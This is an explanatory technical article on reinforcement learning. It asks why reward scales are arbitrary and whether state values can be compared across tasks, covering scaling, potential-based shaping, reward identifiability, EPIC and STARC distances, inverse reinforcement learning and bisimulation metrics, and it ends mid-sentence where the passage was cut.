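# Comparing the values of similar states across tasks when reward scales are arbitrary

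## What do the numbers in a reward function stand for, and who sets them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent tries actions without being shown the right one, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Many agents also learn to predict how much reward they can still expect from their current situation, and this prediction is called the situation's value. Designers choose the reward numbers separately for each task, usually with no common unit in mind, so values from different tasks may not be comparable even when the situations look identical.

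### One corridor, two tasks

A robot is in a corridor with a goal at one end. Its *state* is everything about its situation that affects what can happen next, which here is just its distance from the goal. Its *actions* are to step forward, step back or stand still. A *policy*, such as "always step forward", is a rule that picks an action in each state or gives each action a probability. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns these numbers. A *task* consists of the environment, the reward function and a *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards.

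The *return* is the sum of future rewards after this shrinking:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, and its optimal value is the expected return under the best policy.

Suppose the robot stands three steps from the goal in two tasks that share this corridor. In both, γ is 0.9 and the only reward comes on reaching the goal, which ends the task. That reward is 1 in task A and 50 in task B. Under the best policy, the robot walks straight ahead, receiving nothing on the first two steps and the reward on the third. The starting state's value is therefore 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 in task A and 0.9² × 50 = 40.5 in task B.

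The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average at that state, in units of return. In task A, a robot that stands still for one step and then walks has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. For a policy that always walks, standing still has an advantage of 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.081.

If the designer of task B divides all its rewards by 100, arrival pays 0.5 and the other numbers shrink with it:

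| | Task A | Task B | Task B, rewards ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, three steps away | 0.81 | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| Value, two steps away | 0.9 | 45 | 0.45 |
| Value, one step away | 1 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of standing still, three steps away | −0.081 | −4.05 | −0.0405 |

The division reduces the value of B's starting state from fifty times that of A's to half of it. Neither robot does anything different, because multiplying every reward in a task by the same positive number never changes which behaviour is best. Only task B's *reward scale*, the unit its rewards are measured in, has changed.

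### A preference written as numbers

If 50 and 0.5 work equally well, the designer can hardly have had the number itself in mind. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) make this precise with a designer, Alice, who starts with a task and then looks for a reward function that will get a learning agent, Bob, to pursue it. They define the task as a preference over behaviour, which may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of *trajectories* (an agent's sequences of states and actions). A reward function expresses the task if its returns are consistent with that preference. Abel and colleagues prove that some preferences have no such reward function, at least none that depends only on the current step. The corridor is an easy case, because a reward of 1, 50 or 0.5 for arrival expresses the same preference for arriving sooner.

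When a task has more than one kind of reward, their relative sizes determine how the agent trades one outcome against another. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined these trade-offs in published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared the return from a drive that ends in a crash halfway with the return from never leaving the parking space. They could calculate both returns for nine reward functions, and under seven of them the drive that crashed had the higher return.

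They then asked how much risk each reward function tolerates. For some probability $p$ of a successful trip, with a crash otherwise, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

With made-up returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −10 for a crash, $p$ is one half, so driving has a higher expected return than staying parked as soon as success is likelier than a crash. Multiplying all three numbers by 100 leaves $p$ at one half, but changing only the crash, to −1,000, raises it to about 0.99. Knox and colleagues converted the real figures into kilometres per collision. None of the nine reward functions required driving to be as safe as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver of 16 or 17 before it beat staying parked, though one of the nine came from a racing game. So the proportions between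 rewards within a task mean a great deal, and some of that meaning was apparently unintended. Behaviour can't reveal any meaning in their common unit, and task B in the corridor has only one reward, so it has no proportions to interpret.

### Where the sizes come from

Designers mostly set the numbers in a reward function by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function this way. Knox and colleagues heard the same from all eight teams of driving researchers who described their process. Each team had written down a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the car drove acceptably.

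The size of a number that comes out of this process may depend as much on the learning algorithm as on the aim. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another, where the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 sets of these numbers and ranked them by how well the trained agents met the true aim. When they changed the algorithm, its learning rate or the discount factor, the new ranking was largely unrelated to the old one.

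They also gave the same problem to 30 experts, and 53 per cent wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the one they intended. They attribute this partly to people treating a reward as a mark for each step, while the algorithm adds the marks up. Suppose a designer of the corridor task adds 0.2 for every step the robot spends waiting right next to the goal, because that is a good place to be. A robot that waits there for ever collects 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. In task A, the reward for arriving is only 1, so the robot never arrives. In task B, the reward for arriving is 50, so the same addition is harmless.

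It seems the numbers in a reward function don't have to be very exact, as long as the balance between them is right. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) simulated human arm movement and varied the weight on distance to the target over three orders of magnitude. This made hardly any difference as long as the reward left out physical effort. When the reward included effort, the balance between the two weights mattered, and too large a weight on effort made the simulated person fail at the task. If a thousandfold range of weights gives much the same behaviour, an outsider can learn little from the particular weight in somebody's code.

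Language models can now take over from people in setting the numbers in a reward function, though still largely by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study by researchers from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it, and revises the code based on the result. In one round of one system, eight candidate reward functions for pressing a button produced policies with success rates ranging from 0 to 89 per cent. Additional rounds brought diminishing improvements, probably because most of these reward functions are weighted sums and the later rounds mainly tune the coefficients.

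The machine-written rewards don't share a unit either. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study on a racing game, tuned the weights of reward functions that had worked badly to match one that had worked well. It first maximised their correlation with the successful function. Correlation ignores overall scale, so a separate step was needed to multiply the weights by a fitted constant and make the rewards similar in size.

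*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designed reward as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in the context in which the designer wrote it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) applies this idea to several environments at once. People wrote a separate reward for each environment, which took about half the time of writing one for all of them but left the problem of merging the rewards. Instead of averaging the numbers, the method takes the behaviour that each reward produces in its own environment and infers which single underlying reward would rate all of that behaviour highly. Comparing rewards by the behaviour they produce seems right, given how the numbers came about.

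### Rewards an agent generates for itself

Everything so far concerns *extrinsic* reward, which comes from the designer's statement of the task. Psychologists contrast doing something for a prize with doing it for its own sake, and Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, applies this contrast to machines. An *intrinsic* reward is one that the agent's own machinery generates, such as a bonus for exploring. Barto concedes that the two are hard to distinguish formally. The mathematics takes the reward signal as given, and the learning process treats it the same way whatever its source. He considers this a strength because one theory can cover many problems, but he notes that it sidesteps utility theory, the study of how numbers represent preferences.

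In *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, Guo, Singh and Lewis distinguish the designer's objective reward, which measures how well the agent does, from an internal reward, which guides its actions. In one of their experiments, an agent in a small maze earns reward for eating and loses reward while its shelter is broken, and the amounts change from task to task. The internal reward adds a term, with an adjustable weight, for how recently the agent has visited a place. Because the agent could plan only two steps ahead, it did poorly when guided by the objective reward alone. Agents that adapted the extra term collected more objective reward.

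A learned value may predict the sum of the task reward and a curiosity bonus, which complicates comparisons between tasks. If the corridor robot gets a bonus of 0.05 for each new position it enters, then over three steps the bonus adds about 0.14 to the value of the starting state in either task. That is about 14 per cent of the total value in task A, but only about a third of one per cent in task B.

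### What a comparison could be asking

The two starting states, valued at 0.81 and 40.5, have the same position, the same available moves and the same consequences, so they are alike regardless of their values. But states can be alike in what the robot observes or in what can happen next, and one doesn't guarantee the other. If a locked door stood in front of task B's goal, the two states might match in every feature the robot's camera picks up and still differ in what can happen next.

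A higher value in one task doesn't mean the agent is doing better there. Suppose the robot in task B stands still with probability one half at each step. Its value from three steps away is then about 30.4, far above the 0.81 of the robot in task A. Yet it gets only 75 per cent of the return its task offers, while the robot in task A wastes no steps and gets all of it. Even a share of the possible return measures success only as the reward function defines it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a study in which two of the researchers rated simulated humanoids on walking and crawling. Nine of the 67 learned policies had earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

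Success in the two tasks may not matter equally. The designer may have set task B's reward to 50 because it delivers medicine while task A delivers post, or because the algorithm was slow to learn from a reward of 1. The numbers and the robots' behaviour would be the same in both cases, so watching the robots can't show which reason is right. The evidence has to come from outside the two tasks, either from the designer or from a choice that somebody makes between the tasks.

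Comparing values across tasks is usually unnecessary, because an agent with a single task only has to rank its own options. It matters when an agent should reuse in one task what it learned in another, and Guo and colleagues list value functions among what researchers have tried to transfer. A robot that started task B with task A's values would walk in the right direction from the first step, but every estimate would be fifty times too small.

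Reward scale also matters when tasks compete for effort. Suppose one robot serves both corridors but has enough battery for only one trip, and a controller sends it to the corridor whose starting state has the higher value. The robot goes to B when B's starting state is worth 40.5, but to A if somebody divides B's rewards by 100. The division changes which task the robot does, even though it changes no decision within either task.

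The problem also arises when one agent has several goals at once. A self-driving car has to weigh progress against collisions, fuel, wear and passenger comfort, and its reward function must combine these into one number. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the unit, so that each term has a meaning outside the code. The designer then has to price each term, which is difficult. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier complaint, from researchers who proposed specifying tasks in a form of logic, that it is hard to put a meaningful price even on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

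## Which changes to rewards leave behaviour the same, and what do they do to values?

Dividing all of task B's rewards by 100 changed its values but not the robot's behaviour. Several other changes to rewards also leave behaviour the same, and some alter values far more thoroughly than rescaling does.

### Multiplying and adding

If a designer multiplies every reward by a positive number $a$, the return becomes

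$$G' = a r_1 + \gamma a r_2 + \gamma^2 a r_3 + \dots = aG$$

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $a$ multiplies the value of every state by $a$ under every policy, so the best policy stays the best. A negative $a$ would make the worst policy the best.

Now suppose the designer adds a constant $b$ to the reward for every step. In a task that never ends, the agent collects this bonus on every step whatever it does, so every value rises by

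$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.9, adding a bonus of 0.2 to the reward at every step raises values by 2. The increase is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the best.

The corridor tasks do end when the robot reaches the goal, so the total bonus depends on how long the robot takes. Suppose task A pays an extra 0.2 on every step, wherever the robot is. From three steps away, walking straight to the goal is worth 0.81 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 1.352. Never reaching the goal is worth 2, as it was with the earlier bonus for waiting next to the goal, so it is again the best policy.

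In task A, the robot does better by loitering because arriving gives up all the later bonuses. At the moment of arrival these are worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the reward for arriving is only 1. In general, loitering is better when $b$ is more than $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ times the reward for arriving. This threshold is about 0.11 in task A and 5.6 in task B.

### Potential-based shaping

A designer can also add a different amount to each step, depending on where the step starts and ends. In *potential-based shaping*, the designer picks a function Φ (phi) that gives each state a number, its potential. The reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then becomes

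$$r' = r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is a common way to give an agent hints. If states near the goal have a higher potential, the robot can get some reward for each step in the right direction instead of waiting until it arrives.

Over three steps, from $s_0$ to $s_3$, the extra terms add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

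Everything in the middle cancels. If the task ends at $s_3$, the potential there has to be zero. If the task never ends, the discounting shrinks the last potential towards nothing. Either way only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, so for every policy

$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$$

The amount subtracted depends on where the agent already is, not on what it does next, so it can't affect any decision. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, credit this result to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who also proved a converse. For any addition to the rewards that is not potential-based shaping, there is some environment and some original reward where none of the old best policies is still best.

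In a task that never ends, adding a constant bonus of $b$ per step is the same as shaping with a potential of $-b/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, or −2 in the example. In a task that ends, the potential must be zero at the end. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition of shaping. Shaping task A with a potential of −2 everywhere except at the goal adds 0.2 to the reward on ordinary steps and 2 on arrival. The 2 makes up for the bonuses that the robot gives up by arriving. Walking to the goal is then worth 2.81, and loitering is still worth 2.

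Because Φ can be any function, the designer may set it to the task's optimal value. In task A, Φ is then 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the states three, two and one steps from the goal. The reward for walking from three steps away to two is now 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. The reward for the next step is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the reward for arriving is 1 − 1 = 0. Standing still three steps away gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081. A robot that walks straight to the goal therefore gets zero reward, and every mistake gives it a negative reward. The best policy is the same as before, but the optimal value of every state is now zero.

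The table compares this with three other versions of task A. In the last row, the potentials are 0, 0.5 and 1 for the states three, two and one steps away.

| Version of task A | Value, three steps away | Value, two steps away | Value, one step away | Advantage of standing still, three steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.081 |
| Rewards × 50 | 40.5 | 45 | 50 | −4.05 |
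| Shaped by the optimal value | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.081 |
| Shaped by 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.081 |

The best robot walks straight to the goal in all four versions, but in the last one, values fall as it gets closer. So even within one task, you can't tell from behaviour which of two states has the higher value.

Researchers have used this freedom to carry knowledge from one task to another. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) uses the optimal value from an already solved task as the potential in a new one. It proves that this leaves the new task's best policy unchanged for agents that also get a bonus for keeping their actions somewhat random. In the paper's experiments, the shaping sped up learning. The proof holds for any potential, so the old and new tasks don't need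 a common reward scale, but a potential fifty times too large might guide learning poorly.

Adamczyk and colleagues also cite a result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) about such agents. If the strength of the randomness bonus is fixed, then for any policy that gives every action some chance, and any choice of a number for each state, there is a reward function that makes that policy optimal and those numbers the optimal values. An observer therefore can't infer anything about the values from the policy alone.

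### What is left of a value

Shaping doesn't change advantages. It subtracts Φ(s) from the expected return of every action at state $s$ and from the policy's average there, so the difference between the two stays the same. Scaling multiplies every advantage in the task by the same positive number.

In task A, standing still loses 0.081 of value at the start, three steps from the goal, and 0.1 one step from the goal. Scaling and shaping cannot change the ratio between these losses, so an observer can say that standing still next to the goal is about 23 per cent worse than standing still at the start. The ratio between losses in task A and task B is not fixed in this way. Standing still at the start of task B loses 4.05, but a designer could have written that task's rewards so that the loss was 0.081 or a million.

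Each task's advantages thus have one free positive factor. Saying that a mistake in task B is worse than a mistake in task A requires fixing the ratio between the two factors, called the *exchange rate* between the tasks. The rewards don't determine this ratio because the designer chooses the unit in each task independently.

### What an observer could learn with unlimited data

Scaling and shaping are nearly the only changes to rewards that preserve all of an agent's preferences between policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states that, for a given environment and discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and a change called S′-redistribution.

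Redistribution matters when an action has more than one possible outcome. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that a step forward succeeds with probability 0.8. A designer could give a reward of 1 for every attempt, or 1.25 for a success and nothing for a slip. The expected reward is 1 in both cases, so the two rules have the same consequences for behaviour. Once the floor is dry and every step succeeds, the reward is 1 under the first rule and 1.25 under the second. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that wherever the consequences of an action differ between two environments, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly may have any expected reward at all in the new one.

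In this list of changes, "the same behaviour" means the same ranking of all policies, good and bad. If only the best policy has to stay the same, the designer can change rewards much more freely. Penalising the robot by an extra 7 for standing still two steps from the goal changes the advantage of that mistake from −0.09 to −7.09, but the best policy is still to walk straight ahead. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that a designer could give every state any new optimal value and every inferior action any negative advantage without changing the best policy. Someone who sees only optimal behaviour therefore can't even recover the ratios between advantages.

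They then work out what an observer could infer from other kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited amounts of it. The table omits rewards for steps that can't happen, which hardly any evidence can reveal.

| What the observer has | What remains open | Reward scale |
|---|---|---|
| The expected return of every action in every state | Redistribution | Known |
| All the best policies | Anything that keeps the same actions best | Open |
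| The policy of an agent that makes random mistakes, with a known noise level | Redistribution and shaping | Known |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of behaviour, with a known noise level | Nothing | Known |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, with a known noise level | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Known |
| Choices between gambles over complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state | Open |

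It may look odd that noisy evidence reveals the reward scale while flawless behaviour doesn't. The standard model of noisy comparisons assumes that a person is likelier to make a mistake when two returns are close together:

$$P(\text{prefers trajectory 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_1-G_2)}}$$

Here β (beta) measures how reliable the person is. Suppose β is 1 and the person compares walking straight to the goal with waiting for one step first. In task A the returns are 0.81 for the direct walk and 0.729 for waiting, so the person prefers the direct walk about 52 per cent of the time. In task B the returns differ by 4.05, and the figure rises to 98 per cent. An observer can work out the size of the difference from the error rate.

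But the formula contains only the product of β and the difference. If the person judging task B had a β of 0.02, they would also prefer the direct walk 52 per cent of the time. The scale in these rows of the table comes from assuming that the observer already knows β. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact form of the noise. If people only compare trajectories that begin in the same state, each starting state can also have its own offset, much as each prompt can when people compare a language model's answers.

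### Utility theory and the reward hypothesis

The last row of the table is an old result from economics in a new setting. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked when a person's choices between gambles can be written as the pursuit of a higher expected number, or *utility*. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
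- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which one the person prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, a utility function exists, and it is unique up to a positive affine transformation. This means that the only changes that keep it representing the same preferences are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

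This freedom exists because whoever builds a utility function picks the utilities of the best and worst outcomes. For example, a prompt delivery, the best outcome, might get a utility of 1, and no delivery, the worst, a utility of 0. If a person finds a certain late delivery as good as a 0.6 chance of a prompt delivery, with no delivery otherwise, then a late delivery has a utility of 0.6. With end points of 100 and 40, its utility would be 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76. The 0.6 chance stays the same because the person's choices fix it. The break-even probability of a safe trip in the driving example of Knox and colleagues works the same way, so it also stays the same under any change of scale.

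In reinforcement learning, the return of a complete trajectory serves as the utility. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that the multiplier in the theorem corresponds to scaling the rewards. The added constant corresponds to shaping with the same potential at every starting state, which shifts the returns of all complete trajectories by the same amount.

The values of states can differ in many more ways than by a multiplier and a constant. For a robot that always starts three steps away, every complete trajectory has the same return in the first and last rows of the table of versions of task A, because the starting state's potential is zero. Yet as the robot gets closer, the values rise from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 in the first row and fall from 0.81 to 0.4 to 0 in the last. No multiplier and constant can turn the first set of values into the second without reversing the preference.

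Bowling and colleagues use the same theory to examine Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the conjecture that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single number received step by step. They treat a goal as a preference between gambles over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. The four conditions guarantee a utility for each history, and one could call the change in utility after each step a reward. But an agent might have to remember everything that had happened so far to calculate that reward.

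A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures A and B, and put the same step $t$ in front of both. In terms of utility, the condition is

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

So going through $t$ first shrinks the difference between the futures by a factor γ(t), which may vary with the step but not with the futures. If γ(t) is 1, delaying the better future by one step is no worse than delaying the other. Bowling and colleagues state this without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. They prove that a step-by-step reward can express a set of preferences exactly when those preferences meet all five conditions, and that the reward is then unique up to a positive factor.

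A constant can no longer be added to the utilities, because they give the empty history, in which nothing has happened, a utility of zero. Shaping no longer leaves the preferences unchanged either, because they cover histories that stop at any point, and shaping changes how those histories compare. Adding 0.2 per step would favour long histories over short ones, as it did in task A. Even preferences this detailed leave the reward scale arbitrary.

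People may not meet these conditions. Bowling and colleagues note that completeness requires a view on how to weigh, say, justice against mercy, and that independence is at issue for agents that are averse to risk or have several objectives. For comparing tasks, it matters more whether one set of preferences covers both. Separate preferences for tasks A and B leave two free scale factors, one for each task. If one person's preferences covered gambles that mix outcomes of both tasks, only one factor would be free, and that person's choices would determine the exchange rate between the tasks. Without such choices, setting the rate requires a rule, and there are several competing ones.

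### Picking one representative

Two reward functions can look very different and ask for the same behaviour, so researchers who want to measure how similar two of them are have to cancel out the differences that don't matter. Gleave and colleagues wanted to check a reward function learned from human data without the expense of training an agent on it. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first replaces each reward function with a standard version:

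$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The average is over states $S$ and $S'$ and actions $A$ drawn from distributions the user picks. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers the reward $R(s,a,s')$ but raises the average of $-R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount. The other terms cancel the potential of $s'$ and any constant, so all shaped versions of a reward function have the same standard version.

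EPIC then converts the correlation ρ between the two standard versions into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition. Because correlation ignores scale, two reward functions with different numbers can be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) recommends measures with this property for recognising equivalent rewards.

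STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances built on the same plan. It also cancels redistribution, and it makes the treatment of scale explicit: after standardising a reward function, the user divides it by its own size. One of the standard versions that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues propose is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

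for some fixed policy π. This is the advantage of action $a$ under that policy, so the standard version consists of the quantities that survive shaping. Dividing by a size removes the one remaining factor.

Many definitions of size would work. One is the largest entry in the standard version, which is how much the worst single mistake lowers the return if π is the best policy. Another is the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies. Suppose the corridor in task A has only three positions, with a wall behind the third. The worst single mistake is to step back from the position next to the goal, which lowers the return by 0.19, and the gap between the best and worst policies from the start is 0.81. A shorter task, C, has a single position one step from the goal and the same reward of 1 for arriving. Its worst mistake lowers the return by 0.1, and its gap is 1.

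| Size to divide by | Reward for arriving in task A, after division | Reward for arriving in task C, after division |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single mistake | 5.3 | 10 |
| Gap between best and worst policy | 1.2 | 1 |

By one measure of size, an arrival in task C counts for almost twice as much as an arrival in task A, and by the other it counts for about a fifth less. STARC allows both measures. Choosing a measure also sets a unit for each task, and the robots' behaviour gives no reason to prefer one unit to the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopts one STARC distance as its standard because numerical results require a specific distance.

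STARC distances are meant for judging whether a learned reward resembles the true one, and for that purpose the choice among them matters less in theory than in practice. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proved that all STARC distances for one environment agree to within constant factors. They also tested how well 223 measures predicted the return an agent would lose by pursuing the wrong reward, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with this loss. A STARC distance using the advantage-based version reached 0.856 with one definition of size and distance and 0.873 with another. Changing these definitions in EPIC could lower its correlation to 0.052. Agreement to within a constant factor is good enough for judging resemblance, but it can't determine an exchange rate between tasks, because that rate is itself a constant factor.

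These distances have no unit, so working out how much return is at stake requires the scale of the rewards or returns. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss that multiplies the EPIC distance by the size of the original rewards. The corresponding limit for STARC multiplies the distance by the gap between the best and worst returns. Dividing all rewards by 100 leaves the distances unchanged but also divides both limits by 100.

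### Inferring rewards from behaviour

If the designer's numbers are arbitrary, one alternative to using them is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for a reward function that explains demonstrations of good behaviour. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, point out that many reward functions fit even unlimited demonstrations. Some researchers choose one by a rule of thumb, some add assumptions or evidence until only one is left, and others try to describe the whole set.

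Describing the whole set doesn't avoid the problem of scale. Lazzati and colleagues only consider rewards between −1 and 1. This limits the scale, but if a reward fits the behaviour, so does every smaller positive multiple of it. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes any behaviour optimal.

Lazzati and colleagues then propose grading each reward function by its misfit, which is how far the return of the demonstrated behaviour falls below the best possible return under that function. In their example, an expert slightly prefers a muffin to cake and hates vegetable soup, so always eats the muffin. A reward function that gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup has a misfit of only 0.01. One that gives −1 for the muffin and the cake and 1 for the soup has a misfit of 2. This ranking seems right, but misfit is measured in units of reward, so rescaling can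 reverse it. Dividing the second function by 1,000 reduces its misfit to 0.002, below the first one's, though it is still just as wrong about the soup. They also give a multiplicative version of the measure, which may avoid this problem.

Watching the same expert in more environments wouldn't reveal the reward scale either. Gleave and colleagues show that scaling and shaping don't change the best policies, whatever the environment's dynamics, as long as the states, actions and discount factor stay the same.

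*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) handles the problem with an explicit assumption. The method infers separate rewards for many agents in a shared environment, such as commuters with different views on speed, cost and crowding. The aim is to predict how each would travel if, for instance, a train line closed. Pooling the commuters' data helps when no single commuter has visited every part of the network.

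To identify a single reward function for each commuter, Tran and colleagues impose the same condition on everyone's rewards. In each state, a fixed weighted average of the rewards for the available actions must equal a number chosen in advance, such as zero. This removes the freedom to shape the rewards. They also assume that every commuter maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, and that the weight on this bonus is 1 for everybody, which sets the scale of the rewards. They prove that, under these conditions, only one reward function fits each commuter's behaviour.

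Suppose two commuters choose between a train and a bus, and nothing later depends on the choice. One takes the train 75 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. With a weight of 1 on randomness, the difference in reward between train and bus is the logarithm of the odds, which is about 1.1 for the first commuter and 2.2 for the second. The second commuter might care twice as much, or both might care equally and the second might choose more consistently because of having half the weight on randomness. Both explanations give the same predictions about each commuter's new route, because only the ratio of reward to randomness affects what a person does. But a planner who added up the inferred rewards to decide which line to close would count the second commuter's preference twice as much as the first's, based only on the assumption that both have the same weight on randomness.

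## When does a value learned in one task say anything about a similar state in another?

Similarity between two states is not enough to justify transferring a value from one task to another, because a designer can give two identical corridors values that differ by any factor. Some researchers have tried to include rewards in the measure of similarity, so that states counted as similar must also have similar values. Others start with features that mean the same thing in every task and work out when a value assigned to those features holds in another task.

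### A distance between states of two tasks

Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are again bisimilar. This is a yes-or-no test, and a difference of 0.001 in one reward is enough to fail it. In 2004 Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replaced the test with a distance between states of one task, and later researchers extended it to states of two tasks. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, give the two-task version as

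$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\big\{c_R\,|R_1(s_1,a)-R_2(s_2,a)|+c_T\,W\big(P_1(s_1,a),P_2(s_2,a)\big)\big\}$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second compares where the action leads. $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the probabilities of the possible next states, and $W$, the *Wasserstein distance*, is the least effort needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other. The effort of moving probability from one state to another is the amount moved times the distance $d$ between the states. The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to 1.

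The definition is recursive because the distance between two states depends on the distances between the states that follow them. To compute the distances, one sets them all to zero and applies the formula repeatedly. They converge to a single solution as long as $c_T$ is below 1.

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than an unweighted version of this distance, where $c_R$ is 1 and $c_T$ is γ. The proof works backwards from the end. With no steps left, both values are zero. At each earlier step, the gap between the values is at most the difference in reward plus γ times the previous gap. If $c_R$ is 0.1 and both $c_T$ and γ are 0.9, every distance is a tenth as large, so the values can differ by at most ten times the distance.

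The limit may be far above the real difference. For example, a robot next to the goal in task A can only step forward. In a second version of the task, the floor is slippery, so the step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The expected immediate reward falls from 1 to 0.8. A fifth of the probability also has to move from the goal to the state beside it, which adds about 0.98 per unit before discounting. The unweighted distance is therefore 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.98, or about 0.38, but the two values are 1 and about 0.976, a difference of only about 0.024. A robot that slips loses the reward now but will probably get it a step later, so the two differences should nearly cancel, but the formula adds them.

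### Identical corridors, distant states

The reward for arriving is 50 in task B, compared with 1 in task A. The robot can again only step forward, and the weights are 0.1 and 0.9.

| Steps from the goal | Difference in immediate reward | Distance | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 0.1 × 49 = 4.9 | 49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.41 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 × 4.41 = 3.969 | 39.69 |

The value gap is exactly ten times the distance in every row, so the theorem's limit could not be tighter here. But the corridors differ only in their unit of reward, which accounts for the whole distance.

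The state of task B closest to task A's starting state is B's goal, where the task is over and no more rewards come. The distance to that goal is only 0.081, compared with 3.969 to B's starting state, because A's single reward of 1 is small next to a reward of 50. A robot that copied its actions from the nearest state in task B would be copying from a state where there is nothing left to do.

Gunter and colleagues admit this problem in an appendix. The distance, they write, fails to connect the states of two systems that are identical except for reward scale. They suggest that future work might search for a relative scaling $h$ between 0 and 1, replacing the difference in rewards with

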